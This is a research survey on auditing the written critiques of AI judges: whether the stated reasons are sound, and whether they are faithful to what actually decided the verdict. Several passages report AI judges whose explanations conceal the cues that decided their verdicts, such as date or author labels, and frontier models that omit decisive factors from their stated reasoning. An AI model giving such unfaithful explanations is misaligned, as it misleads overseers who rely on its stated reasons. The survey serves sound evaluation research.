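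Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this effect on writing tasks. When they used a larger critic with the same editor, an AI judge rated the critiques more highly, but the revised answers improved only slightly more on average. When they kept the same critiques and used a larger editor, the editor followed the critiques more closely and the answers improved much more. The improvement therefore depends heavily on the editor, which may be too weak to act on good advice or strong enough to improve an answer without following the advice at all.

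They solve this by having a judge read the request, the original answer, the critique and the revision together. The judge assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the editor acted on it and whether that aspect of the answer improved, then gives a score from 1 to 10.

A simpler precaution is to compare the revised answer with revisions based on other critiques. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model revised its answers using a weaker model's critiques. When the strong model had many attempts at each problem, randomly chosen critiques helped less than the weaker model's own. The worst critiques eventually left the strong model performing slightly worse than it did with no critique. An improvement is evidence for a critique only if it is larger than the improvement from a random one.

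A pairwise judge's critique can also be useful without justifying the judge's choice. Removing the hashtags might improve the ads in answer A, but the hashtags probably weren't the main reason the raters preferred B.

### Each check needs a capable model

All of these methods replace the expert with a model that has to recognise what matters in the two answers. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's lists of issues with human annotations for 500 examples. The model found 29% of the annotated issues, and 32% of the issues it listed matched an annotation. The larger GPT-4o found 30%, and 42% of its issues matched. Some of the unmatched issues may be valid points that the annotators overlooked, but coverage scores based on such lists are still rough.

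GPT-4o-mini is also the model that usually preferred the false answer when Li and colleagues at Albany planted a subtle invented fact. If it listed the invented fact as a strength, a judge that caught the error would get no coverage credit for pointing it out. A verifier that accepted the invented fact could also mark the judge's correct objection as unsupported.

Checking a stated claim can be much easier than finding an issue. A text search can confirm that A never names Tips, but someone first has to think to look for the name. This may be why DeCert detects invented evidence more reliably than missing issues. Other claims, such as that a proof has a gap or that a drug is unsafe for a particular patient, take as much skill to check as to make. For those, the auditor has to be at least as capable as the judge.

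The editing test replaces the problem of grading the critique with that of grading the revised answer. An answer key can do this in mathematics, but for a message to an upset friend, the grader is usually another AI judge. If that judge also favors bullet points, it will prefer the reformatted remarks about the amygdala and count the poor critique as useful.

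## Does the written critique show how the verdict was reached?

An evaluator can use the audits described so far to check whether a critique is sound, meaning that its reasons are true and sufficient for the verdict. Whether the critique is faithful, meaning that those reasons actually produced the verdict, is a separate question.

In the earlier light-travel question, answer A is right and answer B converts the units wrongly. Suppose A is also longer. All four judges in this table pick A.

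| Critique | What decided the verdict | Reason in the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and faithful | The judge found B's conversion error | B converts the units wrongly |
| Sound but unfaithful | A is longer | B converts the units wrongly |
| Faithful but unsound | The judge believed that B used half the speed of light | B uses half the speed of light |
| Neither | A is longer | B uses half the speed of light |

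The second judge can pass every audit of its correct verdicts. Suppose it is the earlier judge that always picks the longer answer. It may find a sound reason for each of its 750 correct verdicts, and its rate of unsound success would then be zero, although it never chose an answer for its quality. The decision-support score that Sun and colleagues use wouldn't detect this either, because it measures whether the verdict follows from the stated reasons, not whether those reasons caused it.

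An unfaithful critique can also hide a good decision, as may have happened in the presentation example. But if that judge did choose A for the bullet points, its critique was unsound but faithful, and a developer could use it to see what to fix.

A critique written before the verdict can determine it, but something other than the stated reasons may have shaped the critique. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that a judge's hesitation couldn't be detected from the probabilities it gave to the possible verdict words, because the critique had already settled the verdict and the verdict word only repeated it. But a judge biased toward the longer answer can spend its whole critique looking for faults in the shorter one. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who developed Rationale Consistency, acknowledge that judges' written reasoning often justifies a biased decision instead of causing it. Their own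 score compares only the texts of the reasons, so it can't distinguish reasoning that caused a decision from reasoning that only justifies it.

### Changing one thing at a time

To test faithfulness, an evaluator changes one thing and checks whether the verdict responds as the critique implies it should.

An evaluator can change something the critique doesn't mention, such as the order of the answers, their length or a label naming the author, and check whether the verdict changes. These are the same edits that reveal shortcuts, but here the evaluator also reads the critiques. If someone shortened A without changing its calculation, the first judge in the table would still pick it, but the second might not.

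Another option is to remove or contradict the stated reason. If someone corrected B's conversion, a judge that had relied on the error should lose its preference for A. It might still pick A about half the time if it has to name a winner, so this test needs many pairs or the option of a tie. *JPO* (2026) describes a similar test of a system that predicts judgments in criminal cases. Legal collaborators took 500 cases and changed one fact in each that should reverse the outcome, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of a drug, then checked whether the prediction changed too. A verdict can rightly stay the same, though, if the critique gave two sufficient reasons and only one was removed.

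The evaluator can ask the judge for a verdict alone and compare it with the verdict that came with a critique. If they differ, writing the critique probably affected the choice. If they match, the judge could have made the same choice without writing a critique, although the critique may still describe its real reasons.

All these tests are better at exposing an unfaithful critique than at confirming a faithful one, because an evaluator can only vary the cues they think of, and the judge may have relied on a different one.

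### Labels that judges follow but don't mention

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) traces the hidden-cue test to Turpin and colleagues (2023). They biased models toward a particular answer and found that the models' step-by-step explanations justified that answer without revealing the bias. Chen and colleagues (2025) later put hints in the prompts of models trained to reason at length. Those models often followed the hints but rarely acknowledged them.

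*The Silent Judge* applies the test to pairwise judges. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair, the prompt gave an invented fact about each text, for example that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers then swapped the two facts and changed nothing else.

GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72 of the 100 question pairs when that answer had the 2025 label and in 42 when it had the 1950 label, so at least 30 verdicts depended on the dates. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its critiques, which cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. On the pairs where the verdict changed, GPT-4o justified a different answer each time, so at most one of its two critiques can have been sound unless the answers were equally good.

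In a larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judges with six kinds of label. The shift in this table is the percentage-point change in how often the judge picked the first text when the labels were swapped. It is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel out.

| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift | Critiques that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
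| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Date | Answers | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Answers | −3 | 46% |

The last row shows the opposite mismatch. Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, but the label had almost no net effect on its verdicts. So an evaluator can't judge whether a label affected the verdict by checking whether the critique mentions it. Gender labels had little effect on any of the six judges, and none of them mentioned gender.

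A date can be relevant to a factual question, so a judge that relies on one isn't necessarily making a mistake. The critique fails because it doesn't mention the date. The prompt asks for the chosen answer first and the reason second, so a judge that follows the format has already chosen by the time it explains. The written reason can still report what caused the choice, but it can't have caused it. These results may not fully apply to generative reward models, which write their critiques before choosing.

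Newer models' explanations are also incomplete. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on decisions such as whether to halt a deployment, not on pairwise judging. The models' explanations did not mention some edits that substantially changed their decisions. This may be partly because some edits are hard to name. A change in the prose, for example, is harder to point to than a changed number.

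### Five judges and 1,000 pairs of equivalent summaries

If two answers differ in quality, it is hard to know how much a label contributed to the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, largely avoided this problem by having one language model write two paraphrased summaries of the same document. Two people checked 100 such pairs. One called 94 of them ties, and the other 92.

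Five small open models judged 1,000 pairs of summaries under several conditions: no labels, labels attributing summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older extraction method, the same labels swapped, and placebo labels that sounded credible but carried no information. The table shows how many times each judge preferred summary 1 when the prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. The prompt allowed ties, but the judges never declared one.

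| Judge | No labels | Summary 1 labelled "LLM" | Labels swapped | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but mostly not because of their content. A judge that relied on the "LLM" label should have switched to summary 2 when the labels were swapped, but all five judges still preferred summary 1. The paper's main measure registers almost no effect from the swapped labels because it counts only movement toward the summary that the label should favour. Perhaps any label strengthened a preference for whichever summary came first, although Tapwal and colleagues report that they randomised the order.

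In another condition, the judges gave a verdict with the swapped labels and then received the original ones. They changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. Mistral and Zephyr had picked summary 1 every time under both sets of labels, so the correction seems to have prompted these changes more than the content of the labels did.

The explanations changed too, even when the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations written with and without labels. This is hard to take at face value, because 0 means identical and 0.5 means unrelated on their scale, so two explanations of the same verdict would have to be close to opposites. The values would make more sense as another measure they define, which is how many explanations changed by more than a set amount. Some rewording is expected anyway, because even a small change to a prompt can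 alter a model's phrasing.

Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency didn't stop them from favoring a summary labeled "LLM". With this prompt, they preferred summary 1 on 97 to 206 pairs without labels and on 660 to 920 pairs when it had the label. They did much better with a stricter procedure, in which the judge first wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries using only those notes, and gave its verdict last. With this procedure, the judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties in all of these conditions, close to the human rate.

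That is promising, but a judge that answered "tie" to everything would have done even better at ignoring the labels. The team would also need to test pairs with a real difference in quality to show that the procedure makes judges rely on their evidence. The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals.

### What happens when judges don't explain themselves

Feng and colleagues ran their consistency test, SAGE, again with a prompt that told the 13 judges to give only a verdict. The table shows the share of pairs on which a judge's verdicts in the two answer orders disagreed.

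| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |

Without explanations, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy pairs and seven on the hard ones. Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rate on the hard pairs rose almost to the 67% expected from guessing. Its explanations therefore had some effect on its verdicts.

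Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need to give explanations, while some of the strongest do as well or better without them. But GPT-4o-mini, the second least consistent judge on the hard pairs when it gave explanations, improved without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's steady results are ambiguous, because it is a reasoning model and may have worked through the comparison before giving its bare verdict.

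SAGE measures consistency, so it can't show how many verdicts changed. A judge could disagree with itself on 25% of pairs under both prompts and still pick different winners. Changes in accuracy are more informative, because accuracy can't rise unless verdicts change. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking mode on and off. For the 4B model, thinking raised accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning pairs and from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat pairs, but only from 95.1% to 96.1% on ordinary chat. The written reasoning must therefore have changed at least 18.7% of the verdicts on each of the first two sets.

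This is good evidence that reasoning in text can decide a verdict, at least on hard pairs. It doesn't show that each stated reason mattered. Labels also still affected the judge's verdicts when it used thinking. For example, when Jayarao and colleagues added a sentence attributing an answer to ChatGPT or a human expert, the 4B model's consistency was 93.2% with thinking and 91.2% without.

### What a passed or failed audit proves

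If a critique fails an audit, the judge didn't justify its verdict, but it may not have guessed, because a model can hold information that never reaches its output. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for such information in 50 open models, using pairs in which the answer that looks better is actually worse. The models' verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers, matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict the labels from a model's internal activations, matched them 84.6% of the time.

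Much of that came from surface features, since length alone predicted about 80% of the labels. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other features, the probe still matched 68.6% of the labels, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. On JudgeBench, however, the probe was hardly better than the verdicts.

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that the activations contain information about the better answer, that the activations influence the verdict, and that the judge used that information to decide. Their experiments establish the first two but not the third. They also compared the probe with the judge's verdicts, not its critiques. The study therefore makes it plausible that a judge can be better at picking the stronger answer than at explaining its choice, but it doesn't show that there was a good decision behind any particular poor critique.

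Similarly, a passed audit shows only that a good reason exists and that the judge could state it, not that the judge used it to reach the verdict. GPT-4o's praise for an answer's clarity may have been true on many of the pairs where the date label decided the verdict, and nobody reading only the critiques would have suspected the label.

An evaluator also needs an intervention to establish that the reasons decided the verdict. With access to the model's weights, the evaluator can even intervene inside the model. Mukherjee and Sitaram identified a pattern in the activations that encodes length, and removing it eliminated the judges' average preference for longer answers. An evaluator could remove that pattern from the judge that picked the correct light-travel answer and rerun the comparison. If the judge then switched to B, length had contributed to its original verdict, even if its remarks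 about the conversion error were sound.

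## How far can the audit itself be trusted?

Most of these audits rely on a language model to decide whether a critique is sound, and that model can be wrong. Researchers estimate how often by having people grade a sample of critiques and comparing their grades with the model's, but the samples so far have been small.

### Forty-nine hand-labelled critiques

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba drew 49 random pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, each with a critique by a generative reward model. They marked each critique as correct or incorrect themselves, then tested three models as auditors. In one test, the auditor read the request, both answers and the critique, and rated the critique's accuracy directly. In another, it used RM-NLHF's F1 matching to compare the critique with the human raters' comments.

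| Auditor | Right when asked directly | Right when matching to human arguments | 95% interval for matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 (73%) | 45 of 49 (92%) | 81% to 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 (49%) | 42 of 49 (86%) | 73% to 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 of 49 (27%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 60% to 84% |

GPT-4o-mini's two scores add up to 49, the number of critiques, which may not be a coincidence. If 13 of the critiques were sound, an auditor that approved everything would be right 13 times, and one that rejected everything would be right 36 times. GPT-4o-mini's apparent improvement could then be a switch from approving every critique to rejecting them all, with no ability to tell sound critiques from unsound ones. Wang and colleagues don't report how many were sound, so nobody can rule this out from the published scores.

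GPT-5 mini was chosen as the auditor for training partly because it cost $2 per million tokens, compared with $15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made 42 correct decisions out of 49, so its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%.

A sample of 49 critiques can establish large differences. GPT-5 mini was right on 18 more critiques when it had human arguments to match, which is too many to attribute to chance. But Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 mini at matching by only three critiques. Even if those were the only three on which the two models differed, chance would produce such a one-sided split a quarter of the time. The team also compared 21 combinations of model and method on the same critiques, so the best scores are probably a little too high.

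The accuracy also doesn't show which way the auditor errs. If 13 critiques were sound and 36 were unsound, GPT-5 mini's seven errors could all be sound critiques it rejected, or all be unsound ones it accepted.

In R-Align, Lai and colleagues checked their auditor, Gemini 3 Pro, on 53 critiques by Qwen3-14B, all from HelpSteer3 and all with correct verdicts. People and Gemini each decided whether each critique agreed with the reference. Gemini's F1 against the people, computed on these yes-or-no decisions and not on lists of arguments, was 0.904. No whole-number counts from 53 cases give the published value of 0.9044 as an ordinary F1, so it is probably an average over the two classes. About five disagreements would produce that average, which would mean 91% agreement, with an interval of 80% to 96%.

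The people in this check judged only whether a critique matched the reference, not whether the reference was right. The check also covers only one judge and one dataset. Lai and colleagues used the same auditor on RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, where the references are not based on reasons given by people.

### Two auditors can agree and both be wrong

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested Rationale Consistency by having both Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, audit the same judges. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (an R-squared of 0.983, where 1 would mean that one set predicts the other perfectly). They say this is because the auditor's task, matching reasons, is fairly easy.

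The result shows that the choice between these two auditors hardly matters, but not that either is right. Suppose 60 of 100 critiques are sound, and two auditors both accept those 60 plus the same 20 vague ones. They would agree on all 100 and be wrong on 20. Models trained on similar text could easily share that leniency.

Disagreement between two auditors shows the minimum error they must be making. When they give different yes-or-no answers about a critique, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 16% of critiques, their error rates must average at least 8%. Even perfect agreement puts no upper limit on their errors, because both can make the same mistake.

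The R-squared is also calculated from each judge's average over many pairs, so errors on individual critiques can cancel out. That is good enough for ranking judges, but a training reward depends on the score of each critique. For training, the team used a smaller auditor, Qwen3 Turbo, which wasn't part of the comparison.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also compared the judges' rankings on HelpSteer3-Atomic and on the creative-writing set, which had different annotators, and found a rank correlation of 0.85. So the ranking is fairly stable, but a score that mostly measured how specifically a model writes might be just as stable. They inspected 93 of the reason lists GPT-5 had extracted and found them faithful to the raters' comments. None of these tests compares the auditor's matches with matches made by people.

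Some auditors are chosen for their agreement with another model rather than with people. To save money in training, Lai and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model they chose because it agreed best with Gemini. Its F1 against Gemini was 0.91 on RewardBench 2 and about 0.84 on the other two datasets. If we treat F1 as a rate of agreement, GPT-OSS differs from Gemini on about 16% of HelpSteer3 critiques, and Gemini differs from people on about 9%. GPT-OSS could then differ from people on 7% to 25% of critiques, depending on how often the two kinds of disagreement fall on the same critique.

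### Correcting the pass rate for the auditor's errors

If people label enough critiques to measure both kinds of error, an evaluator can correct the auditor's pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of sound critiques that the auditor passes, and specificity is the share of unsound critiques that it rejects. Let T be the true share of sound critiques. The auditor passes most of the sound critiques and some of the unsound ones, so

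observed rate = sensitivity × T + (1 − specificity) × (1 − T)

Collecting the terms with T gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × T + 1 − specificity

and therefore

T = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. The formula works the same way for an auditor that grades critiques.

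If an auditor passes 450 of the critiques from the judge with 750 correct verdicts, its pass rate is 60%. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, T is 0.40/0.70, or 57%, so about 429 critiques are sound. The auditor wrongly rejects 43 of those and wrongly passes 64 unsound ones, so its errors nearly cancel.

With other error rates, the same 60% can mean something quite different.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Truly sound | Unsound successes among correct verdicts |
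|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 75% | 25% |

The auditors in the second and third rows would both be right on 85% of an even mix of sound and unsound critiques, close to GPT-5 mini's score on the 49. Yet the corrected share of correct verdicts that are unsound successes is 43% with one auditor and 29% with the other. An evaluator who knows only the overall accuracy can't tell which estimate to use. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the auditor passes sound and unsound critiques equally often, so the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

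The formula also implies that if the auditor has the same error rates on two judges, the observed gap between them equals the true gap times (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the values in the second row, a true gap of 20 points would look like 14. The ranking would still be right, but only because the error rates are assumed to be the same for both judges.

### How many labels does the correction need?

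Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and Lee and colleagues add an interval that allows for this. Write r for the observed pass rate on n critiques, s for the sensitivity estimated from m₁ sound critiques, and t for the specificity estimated from m₀ unsound ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + T² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − T)² × t(1 − t)/m₀]/(s + t − 1)²

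The first term shrinks as the auditor reads more critiques, which is cheap. The other two shrink only as people label more of them.

In the example, suppose people labelled 50 critiques, and the auditor passed 27 of the 30 sound ones and rejected 16 of the 20 unsound ones. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the corrected interval for T is 40% to 73%. Ignoring the auditor's errors would give 56% to 64%. With 500 labels in the same proportions, the corrected interval would be 50% to 64%.

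Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 200 human labels and 10,000 runs per setting. The corrected 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few values where the errors canceled out. They suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. For a judge whose critiques usually pass, most of the additional labels would be for sound critiques.

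Sometimes the evaluator would do better without the auditor. If the 50 labelled critiques were a random sample of the judge's critiques and 30 were sound, the labels alone would give an interval of 46% to 72%, which is narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues show that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before a calibrated model can beat the human labels alone, even if the model's verdicts are free and unlimited. None of the seven models they tested on human comparisons of chatbots met the condition for lower variance, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark.

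The correction stays valid if the audited judge has a higher or lower share of sound critiques than the labelled sample. It fails if the auditor's error rates change, which can happen when the critiques change. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained an auditor on early critiques and found that its accuracy gradually fell as the judge's critiques changed during training, so they had to keep updating it.

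### A reference written to defend the label

Checking the auditor's matches cannot reveal errors in the references themselves. For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, Gemini 3 Pro wrote each reference to justify a given label and was instructed not to decide the winner itself.

If the label is wrong, the model has to write a justification for the worse answer. Suppose someone had mislabelled "about 5 minutes" as the better answer to the question about light's travel time. The reference might list brevity and readability as that answer's strengths. A judge that chose it for its brevity would then pass the audit, while one that noticed the conversion error would choose the other answer and be marked wrong.

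Gemini's verdicts suggest that this could matter. As a judge, it rejected the labelled answer on 37.3% of PPE-Preference pairs, yet it also wrote references in favour of those answers. Many of the labels may be right, or may reflect a reasonable difference in taste. But the references are fluent whether or not the labels are right, and the audit does not record which ones Gemini would have written without the label.

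To measure the problem, one could take pairs with a known right answer, reverse some of the labels, and have the model write reference critiques for them. If critiques favouring the wrong answer then passed about as often as sound critiques did with the right labels, the audit would be measuring agreement with the label more than soundness. Sun and colleagues' DeCert avoids this risk because its audit needs no reference critique, though its list of issues has the weaknesses described earlier.

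### Gemini 3 Pro as author, auditor and contestant

Gemini 3 Pro wrote R-Align's references, audited the critiques, and was also one of the judges. It had the lowest rate of unsound success on all three datasets.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
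| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro's rate is half of GPT-5's or less on every dataset. On PPE-Preference it is less than a quarter, even though Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts matched the labels less often there than those of the other three judges. Gemini 3 Pro may write better critiques, but a model is also likely to raise the same points about a pair when it judges the answers as when it explains the label, and then to recognise its own points when it audits them.

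The correction formula also casts doubt on the audit, because an auditor with a sensitivity of 0.90 can't pass much more than 90% of any judge's critiques, yet Gemini passed 98.4% of its own on PPE-Preference. Its sensitivity to its own critiques must therefore be close to 1, and the 53 critiques by Qwen3-14B can't show whether its sensitivity is as high for other judges' critiques.

Any bias doesn't seem to extend to the whole model family, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as Claude and slightly worse than GPT-5. Having another company's model write the references and audit the critiques would be a more direct test. Lai and colleagues tried other auditors, but they measured how well those agreed with Gemini instead of using them to rescore Gemini's critiques.

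The other two studies have milder overlaps. GPT-5 prepared the reason lists for HelpSteer3-Atomic and was also one of the judges, although people wrote the underlying comments and a Qwen model did the matching. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the auditor in a comparison that included Gemini's own critiques.

### Experts disagree about reasons too

The high agreement in HelpSteer3 is between the raters' scores, not their reasons. Even some of the pairs that Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA kept are labeled 0 because the raters disagreed about which answer was slightly better.

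Wang, Liu and colleagues removed more of the disagreement. Dropping disputed pairs shrank their creative-writing set by 41%, and GPT-5 left conflicting remarks out of HelpSteer3-Atomic. In the Thatcher example, GPT-5 discarded one rater's praise for correctly naming Geoffrey Howe because another rater had complained that the answer didn't point out the user's mistake about the name.

This makes the references cleaner, but it means the scores describe judges on pairs where experts largely agree. It also leaves the best achievable score unknown. The strongest judges recovered about 40% of the experts' reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues see substantial room for improvement, but there would be much less if another expert recovered only 50%. HelpSteer3 has at least three raters per pair, so an evaluator could measure how much an expert recovers by scoring one rater's reasons against those of the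 others.

Agreeing on what makes a reason good can take considerable work. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used two methods to extract the passages that supposedly explained its predictions. Four legal experts worked through twelve pilot decisions and met to resolve their disagreements before settling on guidelines for rating such passages.

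One expert then rated 30 sets of passages, from ten cases and three sources (the two methods and another expert). Three open language models rated the same sets. The best model agreed with the expert on whether the passages were sufficient to infer a violation with a kappa of 0.40 (interval 0.05 to 0.71). When the model also saw examples of the expert's ratings, its kappa was 0.30. Thirty sets are too few to rank the models, and many of the extracted passages were broken fragments, unlike a judge's fluent critique. Still, the result suggests that an auditor that can match reasons may not be able to tell whether they are good enough.

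### How well would an empty critique score?

Namazov and colleagues also include a random baseline, which the audits of judges lack. They measured how well the extracted passages alone supported the model's prediction, and did the same for passages chosen at random. The random passages scored 0.25, one extraction method scored 0.61, and the other scored 0.28. Without the random score, a reader couldn't tell that the second method barely beat random selection on this measure.

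To test an auditor that compares critiques, an evaluator could give it each reference critique alongside a critique of a different pair of answers and measure how often it reports a match. A harder test would use a stock critique that names the right winner and praises it as more accurate and complete. Neither baseline appears in RM-NLHF, R-Align, or the reliability tests for Rationale Consistency.

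The stock critique might do quite well in RM-NLHF. If the reference's only decisive argument is that the winner is more accurate, and the auditor accepts the stock phrase as a match, the critique passes with a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. About half of the reasons in HelpSteer3 mention correctness, so such matches could be common. R-Align's baseline would probably be lower, because its auditor has to reject vague praise that RM-NLHF's auditor can accept.

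These baselines would also help with the correction, because they measure specificity without human labels. Every stock critique is unsound by design, so the share that passes is 1 − specificity for critiques of that kind. If 25% of them passed and the auditor never rejected a sound critique, an observed pass rate of 60% would mean a true rate of (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 47%. Cohen's kappa uses the same calculation, with the stock critique's pass rate as the agreement expected by chance.

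Real unsound critiques are often harder to reject than mismatched ones. The critique that praised the bullet points was about the right request and answers, and what it said about the winner was true. An auditor could reject every mismatched critique and still accept that one.

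## How often do judges choose correctly for poor reasons?

In the published audits, 1.6% to 62.4% of a judge's correct verdicts come with a failing critique. This range reflects both real differences between judges and differences in what each team counted as a failure.

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba measured how often judges chose correctly for poor reasons on HelpSteer3's validation set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the auditor, used their F1 matching to compare each critique with the human raters' comments. The table shows three of the judges, including a 7-billion-parameter model from RM-R1, a family of open generative reward models.

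| Judge | Accuracy | Correct verdicts with a failing critique | Unsound successes per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 214 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 270 |
| RM-R1 7B | 65.0% | 44.2% | 288 |

The third column gives the percentage of correct verdicts that came with a flawed critique, following the description in the paper's introduction and the definition in a later section. The three rates are closer together as percentages of all pairs, because the weakest judge has fewer correct verdicts.

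Wrong verdicts almost always came with a flawed critique. In one of the team's examples, a user wants a comforting message for a friend who has lost a job. Answer A offers sympathy and suggests meeting for coffee. Answer B tells the friend not to stress because everything happens for a reason. The judge picks B, on the grounds that "I'm so sorry to hear" might sound too sombre. The human comment faults B for dismissing the friend's feelings. (The paper presents this as a correct verdict with a nitpicking critique, but the comment clearly favours A, so the verdict seems to be wrong too.)

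The scoring method makes this result nearly inevitable. A judge that picks the wrong answer mostly argues for it, while the reference arguments support the other one. The auditor only matches arguments that praise or criticise the same answer. The result is therefore little evidence of how judges reason when they are wrong.

### The comparison with mathematics

On MATH-500, by contrast, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model tested. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of possible answers. The 7B model they trained into their smaller judge solves 62.9% of MATH-500. With 1,000 equally likely answers, fewer than one in 1,000 of its correct answers would be lucky. A judge with the same accuracy but only two options would get 59% of its correct answers by luck.

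But the two audits weren't equally strict, which may explain part of the gap. In mathematics, the auditor had a full reference solution and assessed whether the model's reasoning was valid. For the judges, it had a few sentences from human raters, and it counted a valid reason against the critique if the raters hadn't mentioned it. A fairer test would give models the same mathematics problems with and without multiple-choice options and audit both sets of derivations in the same way. Wang and colleagues expect multiple-choice questions to have the same problem as pairwise judging, but they didn't test this.

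### Sixteen judges on three benchmarks

Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to audit 16 existing judges. The table shows eight of them. "Unsound" is the share of correct verdicts whose critique failed.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | Unsound | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Unsound | PPE-Preference accuracy | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 90.1% | 4.8% | 69.8% | 8.3% |
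| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 91.6% | 9.4% | 69.2% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5% | 20.5% | 93.4% | 10.3% | 66.6% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat version | 75.9% | 24.9% | 90.2% | 13.9% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1% | 32.9% | 87.1% | 18.3% | 65.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 90.6% | 16.2% | 64.5% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% | 20.1% | 65.2% | 36.9% |
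| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 88.5% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 62.4% |

On HelpSteer3, the accuracy of all 16 judges fell between 72.5% and 79.9%, but their rates of unsound success ranged from 5.6% to 59.0%. RRM-32B and RM-R1-Qwen-32B are both generative reward models with 32 billion parameters, and their accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point, but critiques failed for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 32.9% of RM-R1-Qwen-32B's.

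Sampling error can't explain gaps of that size. If the team used HelpSteer3's usual test set of about 2,000 pairs, each judge gave around 1,500 correct verdicts, and the margin of error on each judge's rate is at most about 2.5 points. The auditor's mistakes are a larger source of uncertainty.

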